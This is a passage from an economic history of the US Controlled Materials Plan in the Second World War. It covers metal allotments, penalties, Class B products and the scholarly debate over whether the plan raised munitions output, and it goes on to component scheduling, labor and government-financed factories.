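Customers without an allotment number could still place small orders with warehouses, which received their own allotments of metal from the Board. To monitor stocks, the Board required any firm holding more than a specified amount of the controlled metals to submit a statement within 15 days of the end of each quarter. The U.S. Naval Institute warned that without proper control of this kind, allotting metal according to bills of materials would make large stocks permanent. A bill showed how much metal a product needed, so a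 firm could submit one for the full amount even if it already had the metal.

The old and new systems ran side by side for several months during the changeover. The Board still needed reports under the Production Requirements Plan for the first quarter of 1943, but on October 31, 1942, six days after the deadline, 11,500 of the 30,000 plants had not filed them. Some subcontractors were so far down the chain that their allotments might not arrive in time for the second quarter. These firms could keep buying as much as they had in the first quarter under the old plan, though mills had to give preference to orders with allotment numbers. Once a firm got its allotment, it had to cancel the same amount of its old authorization so that it could not buy the metal twice.

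On November 6, four days after the announcement, the Board dropped the general requirement to put end-use codes on purchase orders. Its officials expected not to need the codes once the new plan was running, but the copper branch kept asking brass mills, wire mills and foundries what their metal was for.

### Penalties

An allotment number was valuable to a firm with idle machines. A manufacturer could misuse the system by overstating the scrap on its bill of materials, using steel allotted for trucks to make something more profitable, or putting its number on more orders than the allotment covered.

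The Second War Powers Act set a fine and prison term for willful violations of allocation orders. Wartime orders commonly added a further penalty. A petroleum order in the Federal Register of January 1943, for example, also made it a crime to give false information, and it let officials stop an offender's deliveries and withdraw priority help. Losing supplies must have frightened many manufacturers more than the Act's penalties did. A large company could easily pay the maximum fine of $10,000, but a factory that could not buy steel had to close. Officials could also cut off supplies without first winning a criminal case.

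The War Production Board issued enough suspension orders to number them. These orders cut off or restricted the supplies of particular firms, and by January 1945 the Board's monthly guide for manufacturers, *Products and Priorities* (1945), had a separate section for them.

However, most of the enforcement probably came from the bookkeeping. Every allotment came out of a larger one that someone else was responsible for. If a subcontractor asked for too much, the excess had to come from his customer's allotment, leaving the customer with less, and an agency could not make up the difference from outside its own share.

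### Class A and Class B products

Passing allotments of metal down the chain of contracts worked well for something like a tank, but it was a poor way to supply a maker of ball bearings. A bearing factory with 500 customers, each needing a few pounds of bearings, would have to collect 500 small allotments before it could order any steel. Since it makes standard sizes for stock, it may also need the steel before it knows who the customers are. Civilian goods such as lawn mowers had a different problem, because usually no agency had ordered them and so there was no government contract through which to allot the metal.

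The Board therefore divided products into two classes. For Class A products, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, the claimant agency allotted metal to the prime consumer, which passed allotments on to its subcontractors. Manufacturers of Class B products applied directly to the Board. The branch responsible for their industry gave them an allotment from metal it had received through the Office of Civilian Supply.

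Class B consisted of the products on a published list, and anything else made from controlled metal belonged to Class A. The War Production Board's *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942), published on December 21, includes ball bearings, electric motors, storage batteries, spark plugs, valves and machine tools. It also includes bicycles, lawn mowers, bedsprings and dishwashing machines, as well as military equipment such as gun turrets, bomb racks and automatic pilots for aircraft. A manufacturer had to file a separate application for each class of product it made.

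The two routes could easily have led the Board to count the same metal twice. If a truck builder included the steel in its bearings and the bearing factory also applied for that steel, the total would be too high. The Board therefore told manufacturers to leave the metal in Class B parts out of their bills of materials. For the more important parts, manufacturers reported their needs separately, listing ball bearings by type and diameter, for example, and electric motors by dollar value. These figures went up the chain to the agencies and then to the Board, which could compare them with what the bearing and motor factories requested. For most ordinary items, such as bolts, valves and hand trucks, the Board made its own estimates with the agencies' help.

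Some products were hard to classify. According to the Board's 1945 guide, a wooden desk held together with steel nails was a Class B product, because wire nails counted as a controlled material. A desk held together with screws was not, as long as it contained no other controlled metal, because screws were themselves a Class B product. The screw manufacturer had already applied for the steel, so the desk maker needed no allotment.

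The Board also allowed agencies and branches to depart from the list. An agency with a large order for internal combustion engines or tracked tractors could arrange to allot the metal itself. By 1945, agencies could also choose to do this when buying products in a category of civilian-type goods that included farm machinery.

Class B was in effect a smaller version of the Production Requirements Plan. Eberstadt had replaced that plan only for products that had a clear chain of contracts, and he kept its method for the rest.

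### The steel for 1,000 trucks

In a hypothetical example, the Army orders 1,000 trucks. Each takes 2 tons of steel according to its bill of materials, not counting Class B parts such as bearings and spark plugs. The War Department gives the truck builder an allotment of 2,000 tons from its own share. The builder keeps 1,300 tons for the parts it makes itself and passes 200 tons to a body shop and 500 tons to an axle maker. The axle maker keeps 400 tons and passes 100 tons to a forge.

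| Firm | Tons received | Tons it can order from mills | Tons passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck builder | 2,000 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Body shop | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Axle maker | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Forge | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,000 | 800 |

The mills receive orders for 2,000 tons, exactly what the War Department allotted. The total cannot be higher if everyone follows the rules, because a firm that passes on a ton can no longer order that ton itself. The amounts the four firms received add up to 2,800 tons, but 800 of those were transfers between firms, and subtracting them leaves 2,000. The limit is the same however many subcontractors there are, so a chain with 64 links could not claim more steel than a chain with two.

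Priority ratings under the old system had no such limit. The builder would have extended its rating to the body shop and the axle maker, and the axle maker would have extended it to the forge. If each firm had ordered 20 percent extra to be safe, the mills would have received rated orders for 2,400 tons, and the ratings would not have shown that the trucks needed only 2,000.

If the axle maker wants 600 tons instead of 500, it has to persuade the truck builder to give up the extra 100. The builder knows roughly what goes into an axle and will want to see the figures. The plan thus used the builder's knowledge and self-interest to check requests that the Board's clerks had been unable to check.

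But the builder's self-interest could also do harm. If it kept 1,400 tons to be safe and gave the axle maker only 400, the total would still be 2,000 tons, but the Army would be short of axles. The limit also did not show whether the bill was honest. If the builder claimed that a truck took 2.4 tons, the War Department might allot 2,400 tons for the same 1,000 trucks. The department had some reason to check, because it could have used the extra 400 tons of steel for something else. It could do so by comparing the bills of different truck manufacturers.

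One level up, the Requirements Committee likewise divided no more metal than it expected the mills to produce, and each agency divided its own share. Claims could exceed the amount the committee had divided only by the 5 percent that agencies could add.

### What the Board gave up

The War Production Board described the plan as "centralized control" over the division of metal among the agencies, with the agencies and then the firms responsible for the details. The Board decided how much steel the Navy received, the Navy divided it among its shipyards, and each shipyard decided how much to give its subcontractors. The Board also controlled what the mills produced and the metal for Class B products.

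*Full Tide of War* describes this as a transfer of power from the Board to the services and their prime contractors, but adds that new controls on production schedules and labor made the transfer less sweeping than it looks. Gropman says more bluntly that the Board handed most of the metal to the military to divide as it saw fit. Civilian officials stopped trying to set the metal supply of every plant in a Class A chain.

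This can fairly be called a retreat, though the Board had never had much of the control it gave up, because its officials often could not tell what a plant's metal was for. Under the plan, it could set a total that everyone else had to stay within, a power the ratings had never given it.

The plan also repaired some of the damage from Nelson's decision in early 1942 to let the services place their own contracts. An office that signed a contract now had to supply the steel for it from a limited share, so if it signed too many, its own programs ran short.

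The shift of power to private companies is harder to defend. A truck builder could now use government authority to decide how much steel its suppliers received. About 100 very large firms held the vast bulk of the war contracts, according to Gropman, and they chose most of the subcontractors. A small axle maker that had applied to Washington in its own name under the old plan now depended on its customer for both the order and the metal. A small firm that could not find a large one to work for had no claim to any metal unless it made something on the Class B list.

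## Whether the plan raised war production

The War Production Board estimated that American factories made $56.4 billion of munitions in 1943, the year the Controlled Materials Plan took effect, up from $31.6 billion in 1942, both at 1943 costs. For decades most historians gave the plan much of the credit. Landon-Lane and Rockoff examined monthly munitions output and concluded that the plan came too late to have caused much of the increase.

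### The favorable verdict

The journalist Eliot Janeway made the most influential case for the plan in *The Struggle for Survival* (1951). He compared the two annual totals and wrote that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." R. Elberton Smith, the Army's official historian of economic mobilization, was usually more restrained, but in 1959 he likened the plan's launch to D-Day. Alan Milward argued in 1977 that Washington's decisions about priorities had little effect until the plan enforced them, and that without it there would have been too little steel for landing craft. Robert Perez and Edward Willett, in a 1989 biography of Eberstadt, credited the plan with breaking the major bottlenecks in little more than a month after November 2, 1942, but the mills shipped no metal under the plan until April 1943.

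A few writers were less enthusiastic. The economist Seymour Harris thought as early as 1945 that people had oversold the plan. Gropman judges that it "worked well" for controlling what factories built and when, but adds that it required many thousands of people and much time. Rockoff praised the plan in a 1984 book but later argued against it, first alone, in *The Paradox of Planning in World War II*, and then with Landon-Lane.

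Everyone in this dispute agrees that output grew quickly. Kuznets marked down the official figures because he thought the new munitions factories were less efficient than established civilian ones, but his estimate of war output still rose from $28.7 billion in 1942 to $48.2 billion in 1943. John Kendrick's series for national security spending rose from $51.7 billion to $80.4 billion. Depending on the measure, output in 1943 was between 1.56 and 1.78 times as high as in 1942.

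Annual totals are a poor way to judge a policy that began in the middle of a year. Suppose a factory makes one gun in January 1942, two in February, and so on up to 24 in December 1943. It makes 78 guns in the first year and 222 in the second. A manager who changed the rules in July 1943 could claim to have nearly tripled annual output, although monthly output rose by one gun each month both before and after the change.

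Munitions output rose almost fourfold, from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, while the government still relied mainly on priority ratings. Output grew at a slower rate under the plan, so that growth does not by itself show that the plan raised production.

### Output month by month

The War Production Board published a monthly index of munitions production. Its statisticians multiplied the quantity of each item by a fixed price, usually that of August 1943, so that rising prices would not look like rising output. On the index, Landon-Lane and Rockoff marked April 1943, when the plan began partial operation, and July 1943, when it became compulsory. By July, output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Kuznets's separate quarterly estimates of war output rose by only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

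They then tested for trend breaks, the points at which a series starts to grow or shrink at a clearly different rate. If the plan had sped up production, the index should have started to rise faster in the spring or summer of 1943, or soon afterward. Their main test tries each month as the possible break and picks the one where a change in average growth best fits the data. Because it can find only one break at a time, they ran it on two overlapping periods and then on January 1942 to December 1943. They checked the results with another test that allows several breaks.

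The tests found two breaks in the trend of total munitions output, in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, and in December 1943, but none when the plan started. The index rose by about 0.65 points a month before the first break and by 4.35 points a month between the two, then fell by 0.77 points a month after the second.

Most of the separate categories followed a similar pattern. Production of aircraft, ships and communications equipment sped up around January 1942 and turned down between November 1943 and April 1944. Growth in guns and a miscellaneous category slowed before the plan began, and combat and motor vehicles had no clear break. Only ammunition production sped up in 1943, from 2.45 to 2.84 points a month, and it did so in February, two months before the plan started.

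Landon-Lane and Rockoff also ran a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much faster output grew under the plan after accounting for unemployment. A country with millions of idle workers can raise output quickly, but growth gets harder as they find jobs. Without accounting for this, the estimate might attribute to the plan a slowdown that full employment had caused. They used monthly data from January 1942 to each category's peak, because including the later cutbacks would have made the plan look harmful.

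Total munitions output grew an estimated 1.16 percentage points a month faster under the plan. But the estimate was only 0.41 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, and researchers normally want a ratio of about two before they call an effect statistically significant. These figures imply a conventional 95 percent range from roughly minus 4 to plus 7 points a month, so the plan could have slowed production, done nothing or helped a great deal. Landon-Lane and Rockoff concede that the estimates were positive in every category except aircraft, and they call this pattern weak evidence of a benefit.

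The level of output in July 1943 is therefore better evidence than the regression. Output that month was 86 percent of its peak, so it had about 16 percent left to rise. It had been climbing steadily for a year and a half, and part of the remaining rise would probably have come without the plan. Unless production would otherwise have fallen, the plan can have added only a fraction of the 78 percent increase between the annual totals that Janeway relied on.

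### Was metal still scarce?

Rationing can improve production only if demand exceeds supply. By the time the plan was running, the main metal shortages were easing. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel in March 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the later declines to falling orders, since the mills could have made more. According to the official history of the Board's steel division, the mills' capacity for alloy steel exceeded orders throughout the plan.

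The Board's records of allotments also suggest that metal was becoming easier to get. These are the figures for the fourth quarter of 1943, with steel in millions of short tons and the other metals in millions of pounds:

| Material | Requested by agencies | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to contractors | Passed on, as share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.599 | 15.376 | 16.699 | 15.890 | 103% |
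| Alloy steel | 2.944 | 2.409 | 2.607 | 2.417 | 100% |
| Copper | 450.4 | 345.0 | 363.8 | 331.0 | 96% |
| Copper-based alloys | 2,175.5 | 1,819.0 | 1,895.8 | 1,823.4 | 100% |
| Aluminum | 803.4 | 782.5 | 728.0 | 685.7 | 88% |

The agencies requested 27 percent more carbon steel than the mills could supply. Some of this was padding, since an agency that expected a cut had a reason to ask for extra. The Board allotted them 85 percent of their requests, which was still almost 9 percent more than the supply. The Requirements Committee was supposed to stay within the expected supply, but it had also exceeded it in the third quarter, apparently to press the mills to keep production as high as possible.

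The agencies then passed on only 15.890 million tons to their contractors and left about 800,000 tons unused. In the third quarter they had passed on 93 percent of their carbon steel. Officials called this shrinkage "allotment attrition," and the Board's report on the third quarter treated it as a surprise and perhaps a cause for alarm. It also seems that contractors ordered less metal than their allotments allowed and that mills shipped less than the contractors ordered, but there are no figures for those stages.

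Smith suggested four reasons for attrition: agencies had overstated their needs, cut their programs after receiving the metal, kept some back for emergencies, or found other sources. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that only keeping emergency reserves is consistent with a real shortage. If a holder could not get the metal otherwise, an allotment was valuable, and people do not usually let valuable permits go unused. They conclude that supply and demand were close to balance at the official prices.

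This is convincing for aluminum, where the agencies passed on claims to only 88 percent of the supply, but less so for carbon steel. Even after attrition, contractors held claims to slightly more carbon steel than the mills supplied, and the total would not show a shortage of one form, such as plate.

A successful ration should bring demand into line with supply, so unused allotments might show that the plan worked rather than that it was unnecessary. Agencies may have trimmed padded programs because the Board had limited their metal. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether demand had eased before the plan started.

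Materials shortages had at least partly eased before the plan took full effect. The armed services had already cut their programs in the fall of 1942, and copper production peaked before the plan became compulsory. Mortimer Goldstein, who compiled wartime aluminum statistics, found in 1946 that the backlog of overdue aluminum orders did not change substantially under the plan. If the plan had cleared a bottleneck in aluminum, the backlog should have shrunk. There is no similar figure for carbon steel, which was probably the scarcest metal.

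Nelson gave another reason why the allotments had less influence than historians assumed. He wrote in his memoirs that by the time requests for metal came in under the plan, the services had signed the contracts and manufacturers were already looking for supplies. In his view, the Board could not control production at that stage. Nelson was not a neutral witness, since he had fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan took effect. The two had disagreed about whether the Board should concentrate on dividing materials or on scheduling production, and Nelson may also have seen Eberstadt as a rival. But the unused allotments are consistent with his account.

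### The aircraft office's double set of books

The aircraft program shows how an agency could avoid the limits. The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, was the claimant agency for aircraft. In the plan's first months, it asked for more extruded aluminum than it needed (extruded metal is forced through a die to make long shaped pieces). The Board based its allotments on actual production and gave the office less than it had claimed.

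The plan required the office to reduce its aircraft schedule to fit, but the office did not, because it had never needed the full amount. Novick, Anshen and Truppner wrote that the office had a "double set of books," with one figure for its official requirements and another for what production really took. The passage concerns one form of aluminum, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff think later remarks in the book suggest the practice was wider.

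The two figures came into line only after two quarters. By then aluminum production had been falling for about three months, and aircraft production would peak two months later. Most of the aircraft program's growth therefore came before the Board could enforce the plan's central rule on it, so it is hard to credit the plan with that growth.

Rationing metal could restrain an agency only if the Board knew how much metal the agency's program required. In this episode, the Board took about six months to get an accurate statement of need, even though the claimant was a government office with no profit to make from extra aluminum.

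### Efficiency in shipyards and aircraft plants

Even if the plan did not raise total output, it could have helped factories make the same weapons with less metal or labor, for example by reducing hoarding. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for such gains across the munitions industry and in two programs with unusually good records.

Munitions output per ton of steel was already rising steadily before the plan. It peaked in December 1943 after a small spurt that the plan might explain, though the ratio had made similar jumps earlier. Output relative to copper, aluminum and other nonferrous metals rose more sharply, about six months after the plan became compulsory. Goldstein attributed this rise to the war going well rather than to the plan. Aircraft manufacturers expected large cuts in orders, so they used up their stocks instead of buying more.

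Output per worker in munitions rose by about 27 percent in the year to September 1943 and by another 9 percent in the following three months. Landon-Lane and Rockoff see no acceleration that the plan could have caused. The average monthly rate did rise somewhat, from about 2 percent in the year to September to about 3 percent in the next three months. But the employment data come from occasional government estimates, and by June 1944 output per worker had lost most of the gain.

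The U.S. Maritime Commission's shipyards are a fairer test, because they used a lot of carbon steel. The commission built most of the country's wartime merchant fleet, including the mass-produced Liberty cargo ships, and recorded the labor hours and costs of every vessel. Tonnage per labor hour began to rise steadily toward the end of 1942. It rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and a temporary peak a few months later.

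Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this 12 percent as the most the plan could have added to the shipyards' productivity, and they think the true figure was much lower. Several economists have used the same records to study how workers get faster with repetition, and they attribute most of the gain to long production runs. In a study of destroyers, Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn asked former shipyard workers how long runs had produced this gain. Standard templates for cutting parts were one reason, because they saved time when a yard built the same ship repeatedly.

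The 12 percent limit leaves out any benefit from the plan's first three months. This omission is probably minor, since productivity had already been rising for months by April. The limit also depends on the assumption that productivity would not have fallen without the plan, which is harder to check because no group of shipyards stayed outside the plan.

The shipyards' stocks of steel are a more direct test of hoarding. Measured in months of use, they fell after May 1943 and reached their lowest point in August, as one would expect if the plan had made steel deliveries more reliable. But the yards then rebuilt them to about the level of the program's first phases. Better control of stocks should have kept them low for the rest of the war, so a short push for maximum production may explain the dip. Frederic Lane, the commission's historian, wrote that in 1944 engines and skilled people limited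 shipbuilding more than steel did. Any help from the plan therefore came mainly in the second half of 1943.

In the aircraft industry, output per hour of labor rose rapidly in 1943 and kept rising for several quarters after July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff say they cannot rule out that the plan contributed. But Kenneth Middleton, who studied airframe factories for the Labor Department in 1945, gave other reasons for the rise. In 1942 companies had hired inexperienced people ahead of need, and skilled workers spent much of their time training them. In 1943 the new workers knew their jobs, and new factories opened, each specializing in a single model.

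### What a production total can miss

The plan had purposes besides raising output. Novick, Anshen and Truppner, whom Gropman quotes, listed five objectives and wrote that "above all" the plan should cut the arms program to a realistic size. Another objective was balanced production at every stage from the mill to the final assembly line. If the Board took steel from tanks that the Army could not use and gave it to escort ships that the Navy urgently needed, the country would be better armed, though total output might not change.

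Landon-Lane and Rockoff only partly answer whether the plan raised war production. They note that aircraft production peaked in March 1944 and ammunition in January 1945, later than the other categories. These late peaks are weak evidence that the plan had moved scarce metal to the two programs, because both relied on aluminum and copper, which were fairly abundant by then. New aircraft were needed to replace obsolete models and the growing number of bombers lost as they flew deeper into enemy territory. Ammunition production rose late because the heaviest American fighting in Europe came late and planners had underestimated how long Germany and Japan would resist.

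Broad categories do not show whether the Board improved the mix of ships built, however, and Milward's main example was a single type, landing craft. Nelson recalled that Roosevelt moved landing craft into the Navy's most urgent category in 1942 and that they then took resources from many other ships, but that there were still never enough. Econlib's *Wartime Economic Planning*, a review of Alexander Field's 2022 book on the mobilization, quotes Field's explanation that the Navy had shown little interest in landing craft because it expected to capture working ports soon after each assault.

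Better rationing of steel could not correct that mistake, because an agency that did not think it needed a weapon would not ask for the metal to build it. Milward may still be right that the shortage would have been worse without the plan, but testing his claim would require knowing how much steel landing craft would have received under the old rules.

Supporters of the plan could also argue that it began to work before April 1943, because preparing bills of materials over the winter could have led manufacturers to order less surplus metal and schedule work more carefully. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this. The Board had little credibility at the time, and *Business Week* put quotation marks around "final" when it reported on the plan's final version. Manufacturers who did expect strict rationing had good reason to hoard steel while they still could.

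The output data mostly support them. If preparation had helped much, production should have started to grow faster that winter, but only ammunition production did. A defender could reply that growth should have slowed as idle workers and factories ran out, so keeping it steady was an achievement. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tried to test this by allowing for unemployment in their regression, but their estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter.

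Another possibility is that the plan kept production from falling after it had reached a high level, though Landon-Lane and Rockoff find this implausible. They argue that once an aircraft company has a working factory, trained employees, suppliers and secure sources of raw materials, it can keep up its rate of production as long as the orders continue. But the plan was supposed to provide those secure sources of raw materials, and many production lines had stopped in 1942 for lack of metal.

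The danger of this happening again depended on how scarce metal was, and it had largely passed by 1944. According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), the country had "in large part" solved its problems with materials and factories and might have embarrassing surpluses. The Board had an interest in describing its own success, but the falling output of the mills supports its account. The plan is therefore most likely to have prevented stoppages in 1943, when output was still rising and carbon steel was tight. Even then, the Board reported trouble with component shortages for at least half the year.

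### Productivity and the doubtful price of a bomber

Field's research has since weakened the broader story of a wartime production miracle. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output divided by a combined measure of labor and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. The country made more goods mainly by using many more workers and machines.

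This seems to conflict with the rapid gains in shipyards and aircraft plants. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, explains how both can be true. A factory might get steadily better at building B-24 bombers, then stop to install new tools for the B-29. The first B-29s would cost far more, and the cost would fall again as workers gained experience. Costs would fall in almost every month, yet the factory might end the war no more productive than it began.

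The same example shows why the value of munitions output is uncertain. On average, a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. It flew farther, carried more and had a more advanced system for aiming its guns, but no market established whether it was worth three B-24s. If it was worth only two, a statistician who counts it as three overstates the growth of production. Government economists had no good solution during the war. Two of them, Milton Gilbert and George Jaszi, had too little data to measure munitions prices, so they assumed that prices were flat.

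The increase from $31.6 billion to $56.4 billion is therefore less exact than it looks, but this does not strengthen the case for the plan. If statisticians gave too much weight to expensive new models, true output late in the war was lower than the index suggests, and July 1943 was probably even closer to the peak.

In *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (2023), Field writes that manufacturing productivity dropped sharply in 1942 as factories switched to unfamiliar products. It partly recovered in 1943, which he attributes to learning. It fell again in 1944 and 1945 because further product changes and a national labor shortage made production stop and start more often.

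Productivity recovered in 1943, the plan's first year, but Field does not try to determine whether the plan caused the recovery. If irregular metal deliveries had been the main cause of low productivity, productivity should have stayed high in 1944, when metal was plentiful. It fell again, which suggests that the plan could have removed at most one of several obstacles. Field also doubts that the country could have mobilized faster, since the effort peaked in November 1943, less than two years after Pearl Harbor.

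### The gold rush of 1942

Landon-Lane and Rockoff offer their own explanation, which they describe as tentative, for the growth of output. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. After 1848, people went to California because the government would pay much more for gold than it cost them to dig. In 1942, companies and workers rushed toward war contracts for a similar reason. The rush first produced confusion and shortages, and then, after a delay, large numbers of weapons. The time needed to build factories and train workers is enough to explain the delay.

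The timing of the rise in profits fits this account. Adjusted for inflation, corporate profits after taxes rose from about $6.0 billion in 1941 to $9.0 billion in 1942. Alcoa, the dominant aluminum producer, had faced criticism in the late 1930s for expanding too slowly. When the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, the company built new plants, and its production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Among the newcomers, Richard Reynolds used a government loan to enter aluminum refining, and Henry Kaiser went into shipbuilding, magnesium, steel and aircraft. Workers crowded into Charlestown, Indiana, where DuPont was building a powder works, and the population grew from 800 to 15,000.

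Unlike the gold miners of 1849, who paid for their own tools, most firms in the mobilization received some subsidy to build or expand their plants, as Jaworski notes in *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South*. The government also freed metal for war production by banning competing uses. According to Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II*, car manufacturers alone had used 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939, before the ban on civilian production. Rockoff later acknowledged the role of public money, writing in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025) that the country converted its economy "through hard work and spending lots of money."

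Landon-Lane and Rockoff did not test the gold-rush explanation the way they tested the plan. The rise in profits and the break in January 1942 fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the United States entered the war and the government started ordering vast quantities of weapons. The profit motive also does not explain how two companies with equally profitable contracts should have divided a limited amount of copper at a fixed price. In 1942 the rush helped cause the shortages that the plan was supposed to manage.

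The evidence is strong enough to reject Janeway's claim that the plan caused the large increase in output between 1942 and 1943. Most of that increase came before the plan was fully in force, and aircraft production kept growing while the managers of that production evaded the plan's rules. The plan may still have had a smaller benefit, most likely in programs that needed carbon steel in the second half of 1943. Monthly totals may never show how large this benefit was, because every major war program came under the plan at about the same time, leaving no comparable group outside it.

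## What the plan left out: components, labor and government-owned plants

Eberstadt expected the rest of the war economy to adjust once the Board controlled steel, copper and aluminum. In Landon-Lane and Rockoff's account of the idea, an agency that received less metal than it wanted would have to shrink its programs, which would then need fewer workers and fewer uncontrolled materials. This works as long as metal is the scarcest thing a program needs. Suppose the Navy has enough steel for ten ships, but the valve makers can supply only seven. The Navy can start all ten hulls without exceeding its allotment, but three will remain unfinished for lack of valves.

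### Steel but no valves

Components are finished parts, such as valves, motors, pumps and bearings, that go into a larger product. According to *Full Tide of War*, many vital programs had worse shortages of components than of metal. Shipyards, aircraft plants, rubber works and makers of farm machinery needed the same kinds of parts. One type of amphibious landing vehicle had 2,600 components, according to the War Production Board's report for 1944, and each major invasion required thousands of these vehicles.

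More metal often would not have relieved component shortages. In early 1944 the crankshaft was the scarcest part of an internal combustion engine. The forges could make enough rough crankshafts, but factories had too few machines to finish them. The shortage eased after cuts in the aircraft program freed some machines and the Board began to control who received the finished crankshafts. One company made most of the oil and water pumps for these engines and could not expand enough to supply the whole industry.

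The plan covered the metal that a valve factory bought, but not the valves it sold, which customers still ordered under priority ratings. A manufacturer with more AA-1 orders than he could fill had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for parts for an urgent program. The services had also underestimated how many components they would need, so manufacturers expanded too late. Agencies then asked for too many parts too early, partly to push the factories to produce more.

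A shipyard also needs its parts in the right order. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in August 1943 that the main engines have to arrive when the hull is ready for them, and that the smaller machinery has to go in without disturbing the work before or after it.

### Order M-293 and the frozen schedules

Nelson had put Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge of scheduling production in September 1942, the same week he gave Eberstadt the materials program. The two jobs overlapped. Wilson reportedly complained that Eberstadt's aluminum came in sizes and shapes that factories could not turn into the extrusions his aircraft program needed. On February 4, 1943, Nelson moved several industry divisions, including shipbuilding and aluminum, from Eberstadt to Wilson. When he fired Eberstadt less than two weeks later, he gave Wilson both jobs, saying that materials control and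 production control had become "one integrated job." The Board had stopped relying on control of metals alone before the mills shipped any metal under the plan.

It issued General Scheduling Order M-293 on February 26. The order listed the components that had delayed approved programs and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
| Undesignated (least scarce) | The manufacturer reported its capacity and orders to the Board |
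| X | The manufacturer also submitted its delivery schedule, and could ship only on a schedule the Board had approved |
| Y (scarcest) | The buyer needed the Board's approval to place an order, and the Board could choose the factory, which had to accept if the buyer met its regular price and terms |

With these reports, the Board could compare manufacturers' total expected output of a part with the agencies' total demand. If demand was too high, it asked the agencies to adjust their requests. Its staff also went through the manufacturers' order books with agency representatives, who had to justify their orders with a particular program and a realistic date. The Board moved orders between competing firms to fill idle factories and gave difficult work to plants that had shown they could do it. A company making Y components kept its property and profits but could no longer freely choose its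 customers.

The Board could also freeze a schedule, after which only a new Board directive could change the sequence of orders. Officers could no longer move their orders ahead by getting a higher rating or sending someone to the factory to press for faster delivery. This protected manufacturers from constant interruption but made emergencies harder to handle, since even an AAA rating could not move an order.

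The reports showed how many motors a factory still had to deliver, but often not what the motors were for. To find out, the Board introduced the Component Scheduling Plan on June 1, 1943, for a limited number of programs, including ships, tanks and rubber plants. The main contractor told each supplier which product a part was for, how many were needed and when, and the suppliers passed this information on to their own suppliers. The Controlled Materials Plan had used the chain of contracts in much the same way.

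The scheme was voluntary at first. In September 1943 the Board made contractors fill out the forms whenever an agency told them to, and created a new group, Z, for the components concerned. Five months later it abolished the group and simplified the procedure because the paperwork was unworkable.

Metal was probably better suited to this method than components were, because it is easier to count and one ton of steel plate could often replace another. A pump built for an escort ship may not fit a rubber plant, and it is little use to the ship if it arrives six months late. In 1944 the Board also made more than 200 changes to the schedules of individual aircraft models, on top of the regular quarterly revisions, and each one meant adjusting component schedules.

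The Board claimed that no major program had suffered undue delay for lack of materials or components since February 1943, but other parts of the same report make this hard to accept. Manufacturers had met the demand for new engines partly by neglecting spare parts, and by the end of 1944 fifteen companies had a $187 million backlog of marine diesel parts. Until November 1944 the Board had no proper system for telling foundries which castings belonged to urgent programs. Still, scheduling seems to have helped in places. The Board credits it with much of the easing of the ball bearing shortage, which had held up small electric motors for aircraft.

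### Labor

Nelson agreed in the fall of 1942 to give up whatever authority the War Production Board might have had over allocating workers, apparently because he thought the Board was already too big. Leaving labor out of the plan did little harm at first. According to *Mobilizing Labor*, another chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, shortages of industrial workers became acute only in 1943, and only in a few areas, and were never as bad as the shortages of materials and components. By 1944, with metal plentiful, the Board regarded labor as the only really tight resource.

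The War Manpower Commission set ceilings on how many people a plant could employ, but it had no legal power to enforce them. In December 1944, a new regulation allowed the Board to withdraw priority ratings and allocations of materials such as steel from a firm that ignored the hiring rules, if a hearing found that the firm was wasting scarce materials as a result. Control of materials therefore gave the government some hold over labor, but through threats to particular firms rather than the automatic adjustment that Eberstadt had expected.

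### Who paid for the new factories

The Requirements Committee could divide only the metal that existed. Making much more of it required new smelters and mills, and the government paid for most of the wartime industrial expansion. White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, puts total spending on industrial facilities at about $25 billion, of which the government directly financed two thirds. In the First World War, it directly financed only about a tenth of the $6 billion spent on facilities, although it also paid for many private plants indirectly, through higher prices for supplies.

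About half of the federal money came through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lending agency founded during the Depression. Charles Henderson, the corporation's chairman, reports in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* that the corporation built or equipped more than 2,000 industrial plants. It worked mainly through a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, which authorized $8.97 billion of projects between August 1940 and the end of 1945.

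Most of these decisions came before the Controlled Materials Plan. By March 31, 1943, the day before the plan took partial effect, the corporation and its subsidiaries had authorized 81 percent of their wartime spending on plants, based on Henderson's quarterly figures. Large plants could take two years to build, so some of the extra supply that arrived during the plan came from plants authorized in 1941 and 1942.

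The government's share varied widely by industry. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* (2026), the Defense Plant Corporation's investments accounted for 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of its magnesium, 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines and 58 percent of its aluminum smelting and refining. In a letter to the president and Congress, the Department of Commerce (1942) listed $423 million of commitments that would add more than 1.5 billion pounds a year to aluminum capacity. American aluminum production peaked in 1943 at about 1.8 billion pounds.

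Most steel, by contrast, still came from mills that private companies had owned before the war. The government also paid for most of the new steelmaking capacity, but steel production in 1944 was only a third higher than in 1940.

### Why the government kept the title

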